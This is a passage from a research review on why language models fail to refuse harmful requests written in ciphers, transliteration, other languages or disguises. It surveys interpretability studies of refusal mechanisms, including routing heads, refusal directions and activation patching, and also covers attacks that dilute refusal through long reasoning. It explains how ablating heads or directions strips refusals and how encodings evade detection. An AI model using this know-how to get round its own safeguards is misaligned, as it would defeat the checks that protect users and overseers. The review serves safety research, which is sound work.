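A model that responds with off-topic text may be unable to recover the request's meaning, or it may be able to but not do so. Bin Safi used two tests to distinguish these possibilities, without asking the model to act on the request.

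The multiple-choice test gives the model an encoded request and four possible meanings in the language's usual script. The three wrong options are other requests with similar wording and length, so the model is less likely to find the answer by recognising a single word. The test measures the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters. Because the model writes nothing, it has no opportunity to refuse.

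Small models often favour certain answer letters regardless of the question. Gemma-3-1B chose B only twice in 180 questions, although B was right about a quarter of the time. Each of the 50 requests therefore appears four times, with the right option in a different position each time, so a model that always picks the same letter scores exactly 25%.

As a further control, the models had to match a request in its usual script to an exact copy among the four options. In 6 of the 18 combinations of model and encoding, the model scored 90% or lower on this control, so its result on the encoded text would have been meaningless. In the other 12, recovery ranged from 42.0% to 97.5% and was above 76% in ten. The models engaged with the same requests less often than they recovered them, by 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points.

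A request in Latin letters sounds like its counterpart in the usual script, so a model might match sounds without understanding the meaning. To rule this out, Bin Safi repeated the test on five models with the options in English. The table shows each model's results on both versions, alongside the share of requests it engaged with. All figures are percentages, and the dash marks a failed control.

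| Model | Arabic: usual-script options | Arabic: English options | Arabic: engaged | Hindi: usual-script options | Hindi: English options | Hindi: engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5 | 56.5 | 4 | 96.5 | 68.5 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5 | 63.0 | 10 | 95.0 | 75.5 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 63.0 | 16 | 97.5 | 70.5 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.0 | 50.5 | 20 | 55.5 | 47.0 | 32 |
| Gemma-3-4B | – | 56.0 | 32 | 80.5 | 61.5 | 44 |

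The Qwen models score 14 to 28 points lower when the options are in English. They have little trouble with translation, since all five models matched requests in the usual script to English options at least 91% of the time. Some of the higher scores therefore probably came from matching sounds or spellings.

Guessing inflates the comparison as well. A model that understands nothing still scores 25% on the test, but it would not engage with 25% of the requests. If a model either knows the meaning or guesses evenly among the options, the share it knows is

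$$k = \frac{p - 0.25}{0.75}$$

where $p$ is its score. With English options, Qwen3-4B's 56.5% on the Arabic requests becomes 42%, which is still far above the 4% it engaged with. After this correction, the three Qwen models recover 33 to 45 points more than they engage with. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, the difference ranges from 14 points down to −3. The finding that models can recover much more than they act on is therefore strong for the Qwen models and weak for the other two.

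In the conversion test, the model rewrites an encoded request in its usual script, and the result is compared with the correct text, character by character. Five of the six models tested on encoded Hindi reached a similarity of at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 97.5% to 100% of the requests. Gemma-2-2B did so for all 200, with an average similarity of 0.77, yet it engaged with only 6% of them. Reading the characters can't have been the main obstacle for these models. But a model may convert text without understanding it, as a person can read aloud a language they don't understand, so the multiple-choice test with English options is better evidence of understanding.

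The sixth model, Gemma-3-1B, reached the same mark for only 22.5% of the requests but refused 59% of them. A model may refuse requests it cannot read instead of drifting off topic, as Mistral did when Zhang and colleagues measured the harm gap.

### Do models refuse what they can recover?

Models usually don't refuse encoded requests even when they can recover the meaning, so failure to understand doesn't fully explain why they don't refuse. Bin Safi counted a request as recovered if the model chose the right meaning, from options in the usual script, in at least three of the four positions. Models refused 18.0% of the 440 recovered cases and 8.1% of the 160 others. The same models refused at least 84% of the harmful requests in ordinary Arabic, Hindi and English.

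The difference between 18.0% and 8.1% cannot be attributed to recovery alone, because a request that a model can recover may also be shorter or contain a more recognisable harmful word, which could produce a refusal by itself. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) warns against this kind of split in a study of partly translated requests. Translation affects which requests the model understands, so a comparison limited to understood requests covers a different set of requests. In that study, the restriction changed one estimated effect from 5.3 points to 4.6 and another from 5.3 to 6.0.

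The 82% figure does not depend on comparing the two groups. It would be misleading only if many of the 440 cases counted as recovered were not. A model guessing at random would seldom be right in three positions out of four, but one that matched sounds could pass consistently. The split was not repeated with English options.

### Recovery during an ordinary answer

Even perfect recovery on the multiple-choice test would not prove that the model recovers the meaning when it simply answers a request. On the test, the model is told the script, asked for the meaning and shown the right answer among the options, none of which happens with an ordinary encoded request. Bin Safi acknowledges that the information behind a correct choice may not be the information that drives refusal.

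The off-topic responses suggest that the model usually doesn't work out what the encoded request means when it answers normally. A model that understood the request but failed to refuse would tend to write about it. Bin Safi interprets the low engagement the same way, although the title *Recoverable but Unused* could suggest that the model understands the request and ignores its meaning. When the model first wrote out the decoded request, refusal rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and encoding, as expected if the missing step was decoding.

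Responses to harmless requests are weaker evidence that the models that refuse little of this text are the ones that understand little of it. Across the ten models, those that refused more harmful Arabic in Latin letters also tended to engage with more harmless requests in the same form, with a correlation of 0.96. But engagement includes refusals, so a model that refused everything in Latin letters would score high on both measures, and ten models are a small sample.

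To refuse an encoded request on its content, a model has to work out the meaning and then recognise it as harmful. It may leave out one of these steps, even if it can perform both, because language models are often bad at chaining two steps without writing the first one down. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), four models learned invented facts that they could recall perfectly one at a time. When a question combined two facts, they answered well if they wrote out their reasoning, but no better than chance if they answered directly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports the same difficulty when the facts are in the prompt. The prompts contained three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. None of the models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, reliably beat guessing when the question required linking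 two of these sentences.

These experiments concern facts rather than encoded text or refusal, so they only make the explanation plausible. The difficulty is also not absolute, since Claude 3.5 Haiku did get from Dallas through Texas to Austin. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) found some decoding in harmless tasks with substituted wording. Six models did better when the substitution was reversible than when it was not, and this advantage was small but appeared on all four datasets. Models can apparently do some decoding without writing it out, though perhaps not enough to trigger a refusal reliably.

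### Models that read better

An off-topic answer to an encoded request is harmless, but a model that understands the request may give a harmful one. Gemma-3-27B, the largest model in Bin Safi's experiment, refused the most encoded Arabic requests (74%), but it also had the highest shares of on-topic answers (14.0%) and specific harmful content (4.0%). Handa, Zhang and colleagues argue in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* that models that decode better can be more vulnerable to harmful encoded requests.

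Experiments with translated requests support this concern. Translation differs from character substitution because it keeps a language's normal spelling, but it also affects how well the model understands the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten models on harmful requests, which they could answer after opening a web page containing material that directly assisted with them. In a separate test, the models had to summarise the harmful goal in English. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters did this for 99.2% of the English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language.

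In these four languages, the small models were less harmful mainly because they understood less. Harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 52.7% of the responses they gave after opening the page, while refusals stayed near 25% and failed answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Excluding copyright requests, the harmful share fell from 63.8% to 53.7% on requests the models didn't understand, but not on those they did (67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages).

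Four closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI understood more, and their rate of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the same four languages and 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi. Translation also made the models open the page for more requests, which could have changed the mix of requests being compared. When Nawal and colleagues looked only at requests for which a model had also opened the page in English, the closed models' rate still rose, from 45.2% to between 66.0% and 83.9% depending on the language. These rates are high partly because the page supplied harmful material, so they are not comparable with the 1.0% in Bin Safi's experiment. The more important result is that translation reduced harmful answers in models that understood the languages poorly and increased them in models that understood them well.

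Malik and colleagues saw a similar reversal in Qwen3-VL, an image-and-text model with more multilingual training than PALO. It gave unsafe answers least often in English (3%) and most often in Bengali (16%), one of the languages in which PALO had seemed safest. Bin Safi's low harm rates are therefore a poor predictor of harm rates in models that decode well.

Models can also give more harmful answers when they understand requests less well. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested models on spoken requests that mixed languages. They answered fewer harmless requests than when the speaker used a single language (55.7% against 70.9%) and gave more off-topic or uncomprehending replies to them (16.7% against 4.6%). This loss of understanding alone should have reduced harmful answers, but they rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. Mixing languages evidently weakened refusal as well as understanding.

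### Understanding an insult and repeating it

In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026) studied this question without using harmful instructions. They told five models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that someone had called the user a Bangla insult, and asked them to explain what the word meant. They did this for 53 insults with close English equivalents. People then marked whether each explanation was correct and whether it repeated the insult.

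The models explained 97.0% of the English insults correctly and 89.1% of the Bangla ones, but they repeated the insult in 92.8% of responses in both languages. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation of the Bangla insults, correct explanations rose to 94.7% and repetition to 96.2%. Habib and colleagues conclude that understanding does not ensure safe behaviour, because better understanding did not make the models less likely to repeat the insults.

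Repetition is a poor measure of unsafe behaviour here. Someone who asks what an insult means usually needs to see the word in the answer, and an explanation that breaks the word into parts can hardly avoid repeating it. The repetition rate was also already close to its maximum, so it had little room to rise. The equal rates show that the models' poorer understanding of Bangla did not change how often they repeated the word, but not that the models failed to notice harm.

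When the researchers altered the spelling of the Bangla insults, repetition fell to 68.7%, but correct explanations also fell, to 76.2%, and the responses suggested confusion rather than refusal. Malik and colleagues found the same false appearance of safety in PALO.

A rating task in the same study is better evidence that the models misjudge harm. Five native speakers and the models scored the same 100 Bangla expressions from 1 (least offensive) to 5 (most offensive). The models' average score was higher, at 3.9 against the speakers' 3.0. They gave 5.0 to a vulgar idiom that the speakers rated 1.0, but only 3.0 to a graphic threat that the speakers rated 5.0. The researchers think the models react to crude words and miss threats whose meaning depends on the whole phrase. A model with that weakness could decode every word of a request and still underestimate its harm.

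## Why can an encoded request miss the refusal mechanism inside the model?

A model can represent a request as harmful in its activations and still answer it, because later components have to turn that representation into a refusal. An encoded request could therefore escape refusal because the representation of harm never forms properly, or because it forms but doesn't affect the components that produce refusals. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers can't distinguish these cases by refusal rates, although the first calls for more or better safety data and the second for a change in how the model uses the representation. They used a probe to try to determine which case applied to their own encodings, but they list that attempt among the flaws of their method, not among their findings.

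The evidence from translated requests is mixed. Aziz and colleagues found that harmfulness could still be read from the model's activations even as refusals fell, which suggests that the model represents harm but doesn't use that representation to refuse. But *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that the representation itself is worse in languages with less data when the test includes harmless requests that are hard to tell from harmful ones. For encoded requests, the most direct evidence comes from experiments on individual parts of a model.

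### Recognising harm and refusing depend on different parts

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed one ability at a time to see which others survived. They scored each weight (a learned number in the model's layers) by how much the model's harmful answers depended on it. They then zeroed the weights that mattered a lot for harmful answers but little for ordinary tasks. Zeroing at most about 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers in three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, yet the models could still detect harmful requests and explain what made them harmful. When they instead removed the weights behind refusal, the models stopped refusing but could still write harmful answers.

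At first, the models without the harmful-answer weights refused even to explain or detect harm. They did both when the researchers used a prefill, which is text at the start of the answer that the model continues. Refusal therefore seems to block these abilities but leave them intact.

Different models can also represent the same content but respond to it differently. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes a comparison of four models that answered politically sensitive questions in Chinese. A probe identified sensitive questions in all four models, with 94% to 99% accuracy on topics outside its training data. But Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda in 94% of its answers, Zhipu's GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88%, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was evasive in 59%.

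The mismatch between recognizing harm and refusing can also cause over-refusal. According to a summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a model may refuse an instruction that it represents as harmless.

### A routing circuit for refusal

Frank looked for the components that link recognition to refusal in three open models: Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. One set of prompts pairs 120 questions on topics that China censors with similar questions on other topics. For example, it pairs a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 with one about the Berlin Wall in the same year. Another set pairs harmful requests with harmless ones.

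The clearest account is of how the 36-layer Qwen model handles the political questions. A signal that separates sensitive prompts from their partners forms around layers 15 and 16. In layer 17, one attention head puts most of its weight on the sensitive word, whereas in the partner prompt it attends to punctuation. This head adds a small signal to the activations. Several heads in layers 22 and 23 then strengthen that signal in the direction of refusal, although they attend mainly to formatting and position tokens rather than the sensitive word. Frank calls the layer-17 head a gate and the later heads amplifiers. "Routing head" is perhaps a better name for the first, since it does not decide the response by itself. The multi-layer perceptrons account for about 23% of the direct effect on the output.

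Attention patterns alone would not prove that this head matters, so Frank tested it with activation interchange. The model first processes a pair of prompts, then processes one of them again with the head's activations copied from the other. If the head carries information that affects the response, the model should then respond more as it would to the other prompt.

To measure this, Frank took the opening of the model's answer to the ordinary prompt and calculated how improbable the model would find those same words in each condition. If $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token, $s$ the sensitive prompt and $c$ its partner, then

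$$G = \ell(s) - \ell(c)$$

$$N_h = \ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)$$

$$S_h = \ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)$$

The gap between the two prompts before any swap is $G$. Necessity, $N_h$, is how much closer the sensitive prompt gets to an ordinary answer when head $h$ receives its activations from the partner prompt. Sufficiency, $S_h$, is how much the opposite swap moves the ordinary prompt away from its normal answer. A head with both effects can help start the process, while one with only the necessity effect is more likely to pass the signal on or strengthen it.

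Knockout, a cruder test, sets the routing head's output to zero. If later heads then contribute less to refusal, they must depend on the routing head to some degree. The table gives necessity and sufficiency as percentages of $G$, averaged over 120 pairs.

| Model | Layer of routing head | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that knockout weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
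| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

These effects are small, but at least in Qwen they are very unlikely to be due to chance. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the results 10,000 times, and the combined score never reached the observed value. The interchange test covered only ten of Qwen's 1,152 heads, so it may have missed a more important one. The score also reflects more than refusal, since a sentence about Berlin fits a question about Beijing badly even if the model would answer both.

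The knockout test also does not show that every later head depends on the first. In each model, one later head contributed more to refusal after the knockout than before, and in Phi it was the head that Frank names elsewhere as the strongest amplifier. In a check on 20 pairs, knocking out Qwen's routing head weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average. Knocking out ten other heads at similar depths, one at a time, weakened them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most.

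The effect on actual responses is weaker still. When Frank suppressed only the routing head in Phi, the model refused 32 of 33 harmful requests, compared with 33 of 33 normally. Suppressing ten heads across several layers reduced refusals to 8 of 33. People labelled these responses, so this is some of the firmest evidence in the study. It suggests that refusal in Phi depends on many heads together. In Gemma, intervening on a whole group of heads only reduced refusals from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, according to automatic labels.

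A change in an internal signal is a poor guide to whether a model will refuse a given request. Frank compared the two in 96 of Phi's responses. The correlation was 0.43 overall, but −0.09 after removing the differences between interventions, with an error range of −0.38 to 0.22. The change in the signal reflected how strong an intervention was, but did not predict which requests Phi would refuse under the same intervention.

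### What happens to the circuit under a cipher

Frank then encoded the prompts with a letter-substitution cipher and measured the detection signal again. Qwen received the political questions, while Phi and Gemma received the harmful requests. The signal's scale differs between models, so only the percentages can be compared.

| Model | Layer measured | Plain text | Cipher | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
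| Qwen3-8B | 35 | 142.3 | 48.5 | 66% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 14 | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% |

In Qwen, sensitive requests in plain text score 142.3 on this measure and ordinary questions score 110.5, so sensitive content accounts for only about 32 points. The cipher lowers the score by 94 points, to less than half the level of an ordinary question. Most of that fall must come from something other than the loss of sensitive content, probably the unusual form of the text, so it doesn't show that the cipher hid two-thirds or more of the sensitive content from the model.

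All three measurements also come from layers after the routing head, and the routing head can use only what earlier layers have computed. The signal at the routing head's own layer matters more, and there encoded prompts look much like harmless ones. At layer 17 in Qwen, encoded prompts scored 5.1 and ordinary questions scored 7.3.

The interchange test also indicates that the routing head receives less usable input. Under the cipher, its necessity fell by about 99% in Phi and Gemma and by 70% in Qwen, and its sufficiency by about 86% and 35% respectively. These percentages measure changes in the detection signal rather than in the probability of an answer, so they can't be combined with the figures in the earlier table. According to automatic labels, the models mostly decoded the encoded prompts or treated them as puzzles.

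In Phi, the detection signal then rises in layers 24 to 29 above the level for harmless requests, long after the routing head in layer 13. An encoded request may therefore miss the refusal mechanism because the model decodes enough of it to detect harm only after the head that would normally trigger a refusal has run.

The order of layers makes such a delay hard to repair. A head in layer 13 can use only the output of layer 12 and below, at its own position and earlier ones. If a sign of harm first appears in layer 24, that head can't use it, even at later tokens. The information can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it out, because the written words then pass through every layer. This would help explain why Bin Safi found that models usually refused more often when they first wrote out the decoded request.

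### Does restoring the signal prove that the model decodes too late?

To test whether the missing signal was the cause, Frank copied the routing head's activation from the plain-text version of each request into the encoded version, at the last token of the prompt. Phi had refused none of the 120 encoded requests before the copy. Afterward, an automatic check labelled 58 of its responses as refusals. The components after the routing head could evidently still produce a refusal under the cipher when they received the right signal.

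The same test on Qwen produced no refusals, even when Frank copied the activations of up to ten heads, but this is weak evidence against the timing account. Qwen had little refusal to restore, since by the same automatic check it refused only 9 of the 120 political questions in plain text. It gave slanted or factual answers on most of the censored topics. The check misses many refusals, as two people who labelled the plain-text responses counted 22 and 44. The test also changed activations only at the last token and left out the multi-layer perceptrons.

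Phi's 58 refusals are better evidence, but they don't show that Phi's later layers recover the request's meaning. The copied activation came from a run with the request in plain words, so it could have triggered a refusal even if the model had understood nothing of the encoded text.

A control experiment by Bin Safi makes this a serious concern. Bin Safi copied the whole activation at the last token from a request in its usual script into the encoded version of the same request, then repeated this with activations from an unrelated harmful request. At the layer where the matching request restored refusal most, its advantage over the unrelated one was less than 10 percentage points in 27 of 30 combinations of model and encoding, and the largest advantage was 16.7 points. The copied activations seem to have carried a general signal to refuse rather than the particular request's missing meaning.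 Frank copied activations only from matching requests, so the results for Phi may have the same explanation.

The late rise in Phi's detection signal is also ambiguous. The model may have partly decoded the request, or the rise may be a by-product of processing a cipher. Frank leaves both possibilities open. One way to test this would be to encode harmless requests and see whether the signal rises just as much, the same comparison used to calculate the harm gap for refusals.

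Models may also use more than one refusal mechanism for encoded requests. Bin Safi took encoded requests that models did refuse and removed the refusal direction computed from requests in ordinary script. For Arabic in Latin letters, this turned 100% of refusals into compliance in Gemma-2-9B, 72% in Gemma-3-1B and 45% in Gemma-3-27B. For English with substituted characters, it turned only 29% in Gemma-2-9B and none in Llama-3.2-3B. Removing a random direction had no effect in any of these cases.

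Bin Safi concludes that models refuse through the usual mechanism when they read little of an encoding, and through something else when they read it well. The data don't quite fit that division, because Gemma-3-27B engaged with 88% of the encoded Arabic requests, about as much as the other two models did with substituted English, yet removing the direction still had a large effect. The kind of encoding could equally explain the difference. For Llama, removal affected only 22% to 30% of refusals even in plain English, so the direction had little influence on that model's refusals to begin with. Each figure also comes from only 17 to 46 refused requests. It is safer to conclude that some refusals of encoded text don't depend on the direction that produces most ordinary refusals.

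### Heads that disguises suppress and heads that stay active

The timing account applies to text that the model has to decode. Other disguises leave the request readable, so a lack of time to decode it can't explain why a model misses it. Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied such cases in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, using Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. From about 10,000 disguised harmful requests, they kept those where the model refused the plain version but answered the disguised one. This left 176 requests for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B.

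They traced the refusal direction back from the middle of the model to see how much each earlier attention head contributed to it, and compared these contributions for harmless requests, plain harmful requests and successfully disguised ones. In the two Llama models, 21 and 20 heads respectively contributed to refusal for plain harmful requests but much less for disguised ones. More than 60% of these heads were in the first four layers. Another 17 and 19 heads, mostly in layers 5 to 12, became more active when the request was disguised.

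Suppressing heads of the first type was enough to prevent most refusals. When Yin and colleagues pushed the output of eight of these heads away from refusal, the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered rose from about zero to 95.0% for Llama-3, and to 81.6% for Llama-2. The same push on about 20 randomly chosen heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively. They don't claim that every successful disguise works this way.

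The words of the request affected both types of head similarly, but the added text lowered the activity of the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the surviving heads by about as much. Arditi and colleagues had seen a similar effect of added text in Qwen 1.8B.

Yin and colleagues think the surviving heads still produce harm signals when a request is disguised. When they suppressed these heads as well, average activity in the later layers fell by 14% in Llama-3 and 18% in Llama-2. But the disguises had already reduced that activity to 72% and 56% of its level for plain harmful requests, so the signals only partly survived. If the added text is what makes these heads more active, they may be reacting to the disguise rather than the harm, and a harmless request inside the same text might activate them too.

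The stronger evidence that some harm signal remains comes from a detector the researchers built from a broader set of activations, including many outside these two groups of heads. Across ten test sets, half harmful and half harmless, it classified requests better than the models' own refusals did. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detector averaged 0.888 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.797 for the model's refusals. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the detector averaged 0.853 and the refusals 0.470.

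*HARC* (2026) proposes a compatible explanation for Llama-3.1-8B. The directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in that model's late layers, and some disguises may work by suppressing the refusal direction, whether or not the harm signal is present. But when requests were written in a cipher, Frank found little harm signal at the point where routing begins. Training that protects the suppressed heads could help with readable disguises but not with encoded requests, which contain nothing those heads can detect.

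### What information does refusal depend on?

Even when a model processes a request accurately, whether it refuses may depend on only part of the information it has extracted. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared refusal with moral judgment, the model's classification of an action as right or wrong. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B, an Allen Institute for AI model available in versions saved throughout its training.

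The directions that separate moral from neutral text formed during pretraining, and fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees but did not replace them. The refusal direction was largely new after fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model. This fits the idea of mismatched generalisation, in which safety training covers less than pretraining.

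Reblitz-Richardson then used a more selective form of activation interchange. For 42 pairs of matched requests, the experiment swapped only the part of the activation that lies along the $k$ most important moral directions, and compared the effect with that of a full swap:

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of swapping } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of the full swap}}$$

| Directions swapped ($k$) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
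|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ for moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| $R$ for refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Swapping more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Swapping a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, slightly more than swapping all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow sense of harm rather than on the model's wider moral knowledge.

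That conclusion is slightly stronger than the numbers support. The harm direction's share of the effect on refusal is 0.33, which leaves two-thirds unexplained. The difference between judgment and refusal is also uncertain, because the margin of error for a closely related comparison includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). OLMo is also an odd model for studying refusal, since it refused only about 17% of the most clearly ill-intentioned requests on a test of graded severity. Finally, the experiment measured movement along an internal refusal direction, not whether the model refused.

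Other model families gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the moral directions produced 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while swapping the harm direction alone produced 59%. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to draw on moral content broadly. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60, whereas OLMo's accuracy hardly changed. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, at 54% for the moral directions and 38% for harm alone, but 19 pairs were too few to classify it. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the only evidence is that its refusal direction was more similar to harm (0.49) than to the rest of the moral content (0.13).

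The model families also differ in the layer at which refusal becomes fixed. In Llama, swapping in activations from a harmless request reduced the refusal signal before layer 15, but no longer did so reliably at layer 16. In OLMo, the same swap still reduced the signal at that depth. If refusal becomes fixed early, a meaning that emerges in later layers would be less likely to change the response.

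None of these experiments used encoded requests, so that link is a conjecture. It can't by itself explain why Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly every request written in look-alike characters but few of Bin Safi's harmful Hindi requests written in Latin letters.

### Signs of concern before a harmful answer

The experiments so far describe activations with numbers. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) instead used a verbaliser, a second model that other researchers had trained to describe an activation in words. They gave Gemma-3-27B 20 unsafe medical requests, such as one to fabricate trial data, and 20 harmless medical questions. The verbaliser described Gemma's activation at every token of the request and the answer. Another language model labelled each description as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal.

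Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and answered the other 6. The table counts the requests with at least one description of each kind.

| Requests | Concern while reading | Refusal while reading | Refusal while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, refused | 11 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Unsafe, answered | 6 of 6 | – | 0 of 6 |
| Harmless | 0 of 20 | – | – |

Signs of concern appeared for all six unsafe requests that Gemma answered, so they did not predict whether it would refuse. These requests were in plain words, so this is another case in which a model with no secondary task seems to detect harm and answer anyway.

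The descriptions may overstate what the model had detected. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser can add information of its own, and a description of a request to fabricate data would probably sound like a safety concern whether or not Gemma's refusal mechanism had detected anything. The harmless questions produced no such descriptions, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because those questions contained nothing alarming to describe. The sample is also small, the unsafe requests were blatant, and no person checked the labels in this part of the study.

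Hauke and colleagues also suggest that the model commits to a refusal only once it starts to answer, but other evidence makes that doubtful. In Qwen, Frank found almost the same refusal signal at the last token of the prompt as at the first token of the answer, and Arditi and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from tokens before the answer. The verbaliser used only one of Gemma's 62 layers and may have missed a refusal signal elsewhere. Descriptions of a model's activations can also be expected to mention a refusal once the model is writing one.

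## Does long reasoning weaken refusal or strengthen it?

Reasoning before answering could make a model's refusals more or less reliable. It could help by giving the model room to work out what a request means, recall a safety rule that applies and revise its first impression. Writing out the reasoning also offers a way around the timing problem that Frank's cipher experiments suggested. OpenAI's deliberative alignment builds on this idea by training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer.

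But long reasoning about something else may weaken refusal by making the harmful request a small part of the text the model draws on, as when it has just written 20 pages about a seating plan. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) call this effect "refusal dilution" in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*.

### The arithmetic of dilution

If an attention head weighted all tokens equally, a 50-token request would receive $50/(50+N)$ of its attention, where $N$ is the number of other tokens the head can attend to. That share is 4.8% when $N$ is 1,000 and 0.1% when $N$ is 47,000.

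Real attention is not equal, because heads score some tokens higher than others. If every request token scores $s$ points higher than every other token, the request's share is

$$\frac{50\,e^{s}}{50\,e^{s} + N}$$

To keep half of the weight, the request needs an advantage of $s = \ln(N/50)$. This is 3.0 points when $N$ is 1,000 tokens and 6.8 when $N$ is 47,000, so 47 times as much text requires less than 4 extra points.

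The request can also affect the answer indirectly, because the reasoning may restate it and the activations at later tokens carry information from earlier ones. An attention head that gives the original 50 tokens almost no weight may still draw on a later token that summarises them. The equal-weight figures therefore illustrate crowding but don't estimate how much of a request a model loses.

### Measurements of dilution

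Zhao and colleagues' paper mainly presents an attack, but it also includes measurements relevant to this idea. In the simplest, s1-32B, an open reasoning model, complied with 27% of 100 harmful requests with minimal reasoning, 51% with its natural amount and 80% with extended reasoning. These differences are too large to be due to chance. However, the extended condition changed the instructions as well as the length, so length alone may not explain the rise from 51% to 80%. The rise from 27% to 51% is between almost no reasoning and an ordinary amount, so it provides little evidence about whether long reasoning weakens refusal more than short reasoning does.

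A measurement inside Qwen3-14B isolates length better. Zhao and colleagues computed a refusal direction by Arditi and colleagues' method and confirmed that it affects behaviour. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless ones from 94% to 1%. They then measured how far the activation at the last token points along that direction:

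$$\mathcal{R} = \langle h_{\text{last}},\, v_{\text{refusal}} \rangle$$

They kept the material around the request the same and cut the model's reasoning off at six lengths, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning grew, the signal $\mathcal{R}$ fell for harmful requests, mostly in the late layers, but hardly changed for harmless ones. The pattern was similar in GPT-OSS-20B. This is good evidence that longer reasoning can weaken the signal even when the prompt stays the same. It is weaker evidence about refusals themselves, since Frank found in Phi that changes in such a signal did not predict which requests the model would refuse.

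The attention measurements cover a narrower range, from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens of reasoning. For each head, Zhao and colleagues divided the weight on the harmful request by the weight on the harmless part of the prompt:

$$A = \frac{\sum_{t \in H} a_t}{\sum_{t \in P} a_t}$$

Here $a_t$ is the weight on token $t$, $H$ is the set of tokens in the request, and $P$ is the set in the harmless part. The ratio fell as the reasoning got longer, most clearly in layers 15 to 35 of 40. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of dilution.

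Crowding alone can't explain the fall in $A$. Extra tokens increase the sum that the softmax divides by, which shrinks the top and bottom of $A$ in the same proportion. If the scores were fixed, $A$ would be the same after 4,000 tokens as after 1,000. The scores must therefore have changed, with the heads giving more weight to the harmless part of the prompt relative to the request. This looks more like attention following the current task than the request being diluted by extra tokens.

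Zhao and colleagues also identified 60 attention heads in layers 15 to 35 whose ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew longer. Removing six of these heads weakened the refusal signal more than removing six random ones, and the selected heads in layers 15 to 23 mattered more than the deeper ones. These heads evidently help produce the signal, but the test doesn't establish that their shift in attention causes the model to refuse less. Researchers could test this directly by restoring the heads' attention to the request late in a long trace and counting the refusals.

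The attack succeeded against GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, on 36 of 50 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low effort and 34 (68%) at high effort. These results show no simple trend, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Effort is also an imperfect measure of reasoning length, because the setting may not directly control how much reasoning the model writes.

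### When does a reasoning model settle on refusing?

If a model's response were fixed before it began to reason, the reasoning could not strengthen or weaken a refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. Four open models each wrote five reasoning traces per prompt and five answers per trace. The researchers scored how fully each answer complied, from 0 to 1, and compared how much the scores varied among all the answers to a prompt with how much they varied among answers that followed the same trace.

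A refusal scores 0 and full compliance scores 1. For many prompts, scores varied between reasoning traces but barely varied among responses that followed the same trace. Fixing the trace substantially reduced the variation in all four models, and in GPT-OSS-20B it brought the average standard deviation down to 0.003. The same request can therefore be refused or answered depending on which trace the model happens to write.

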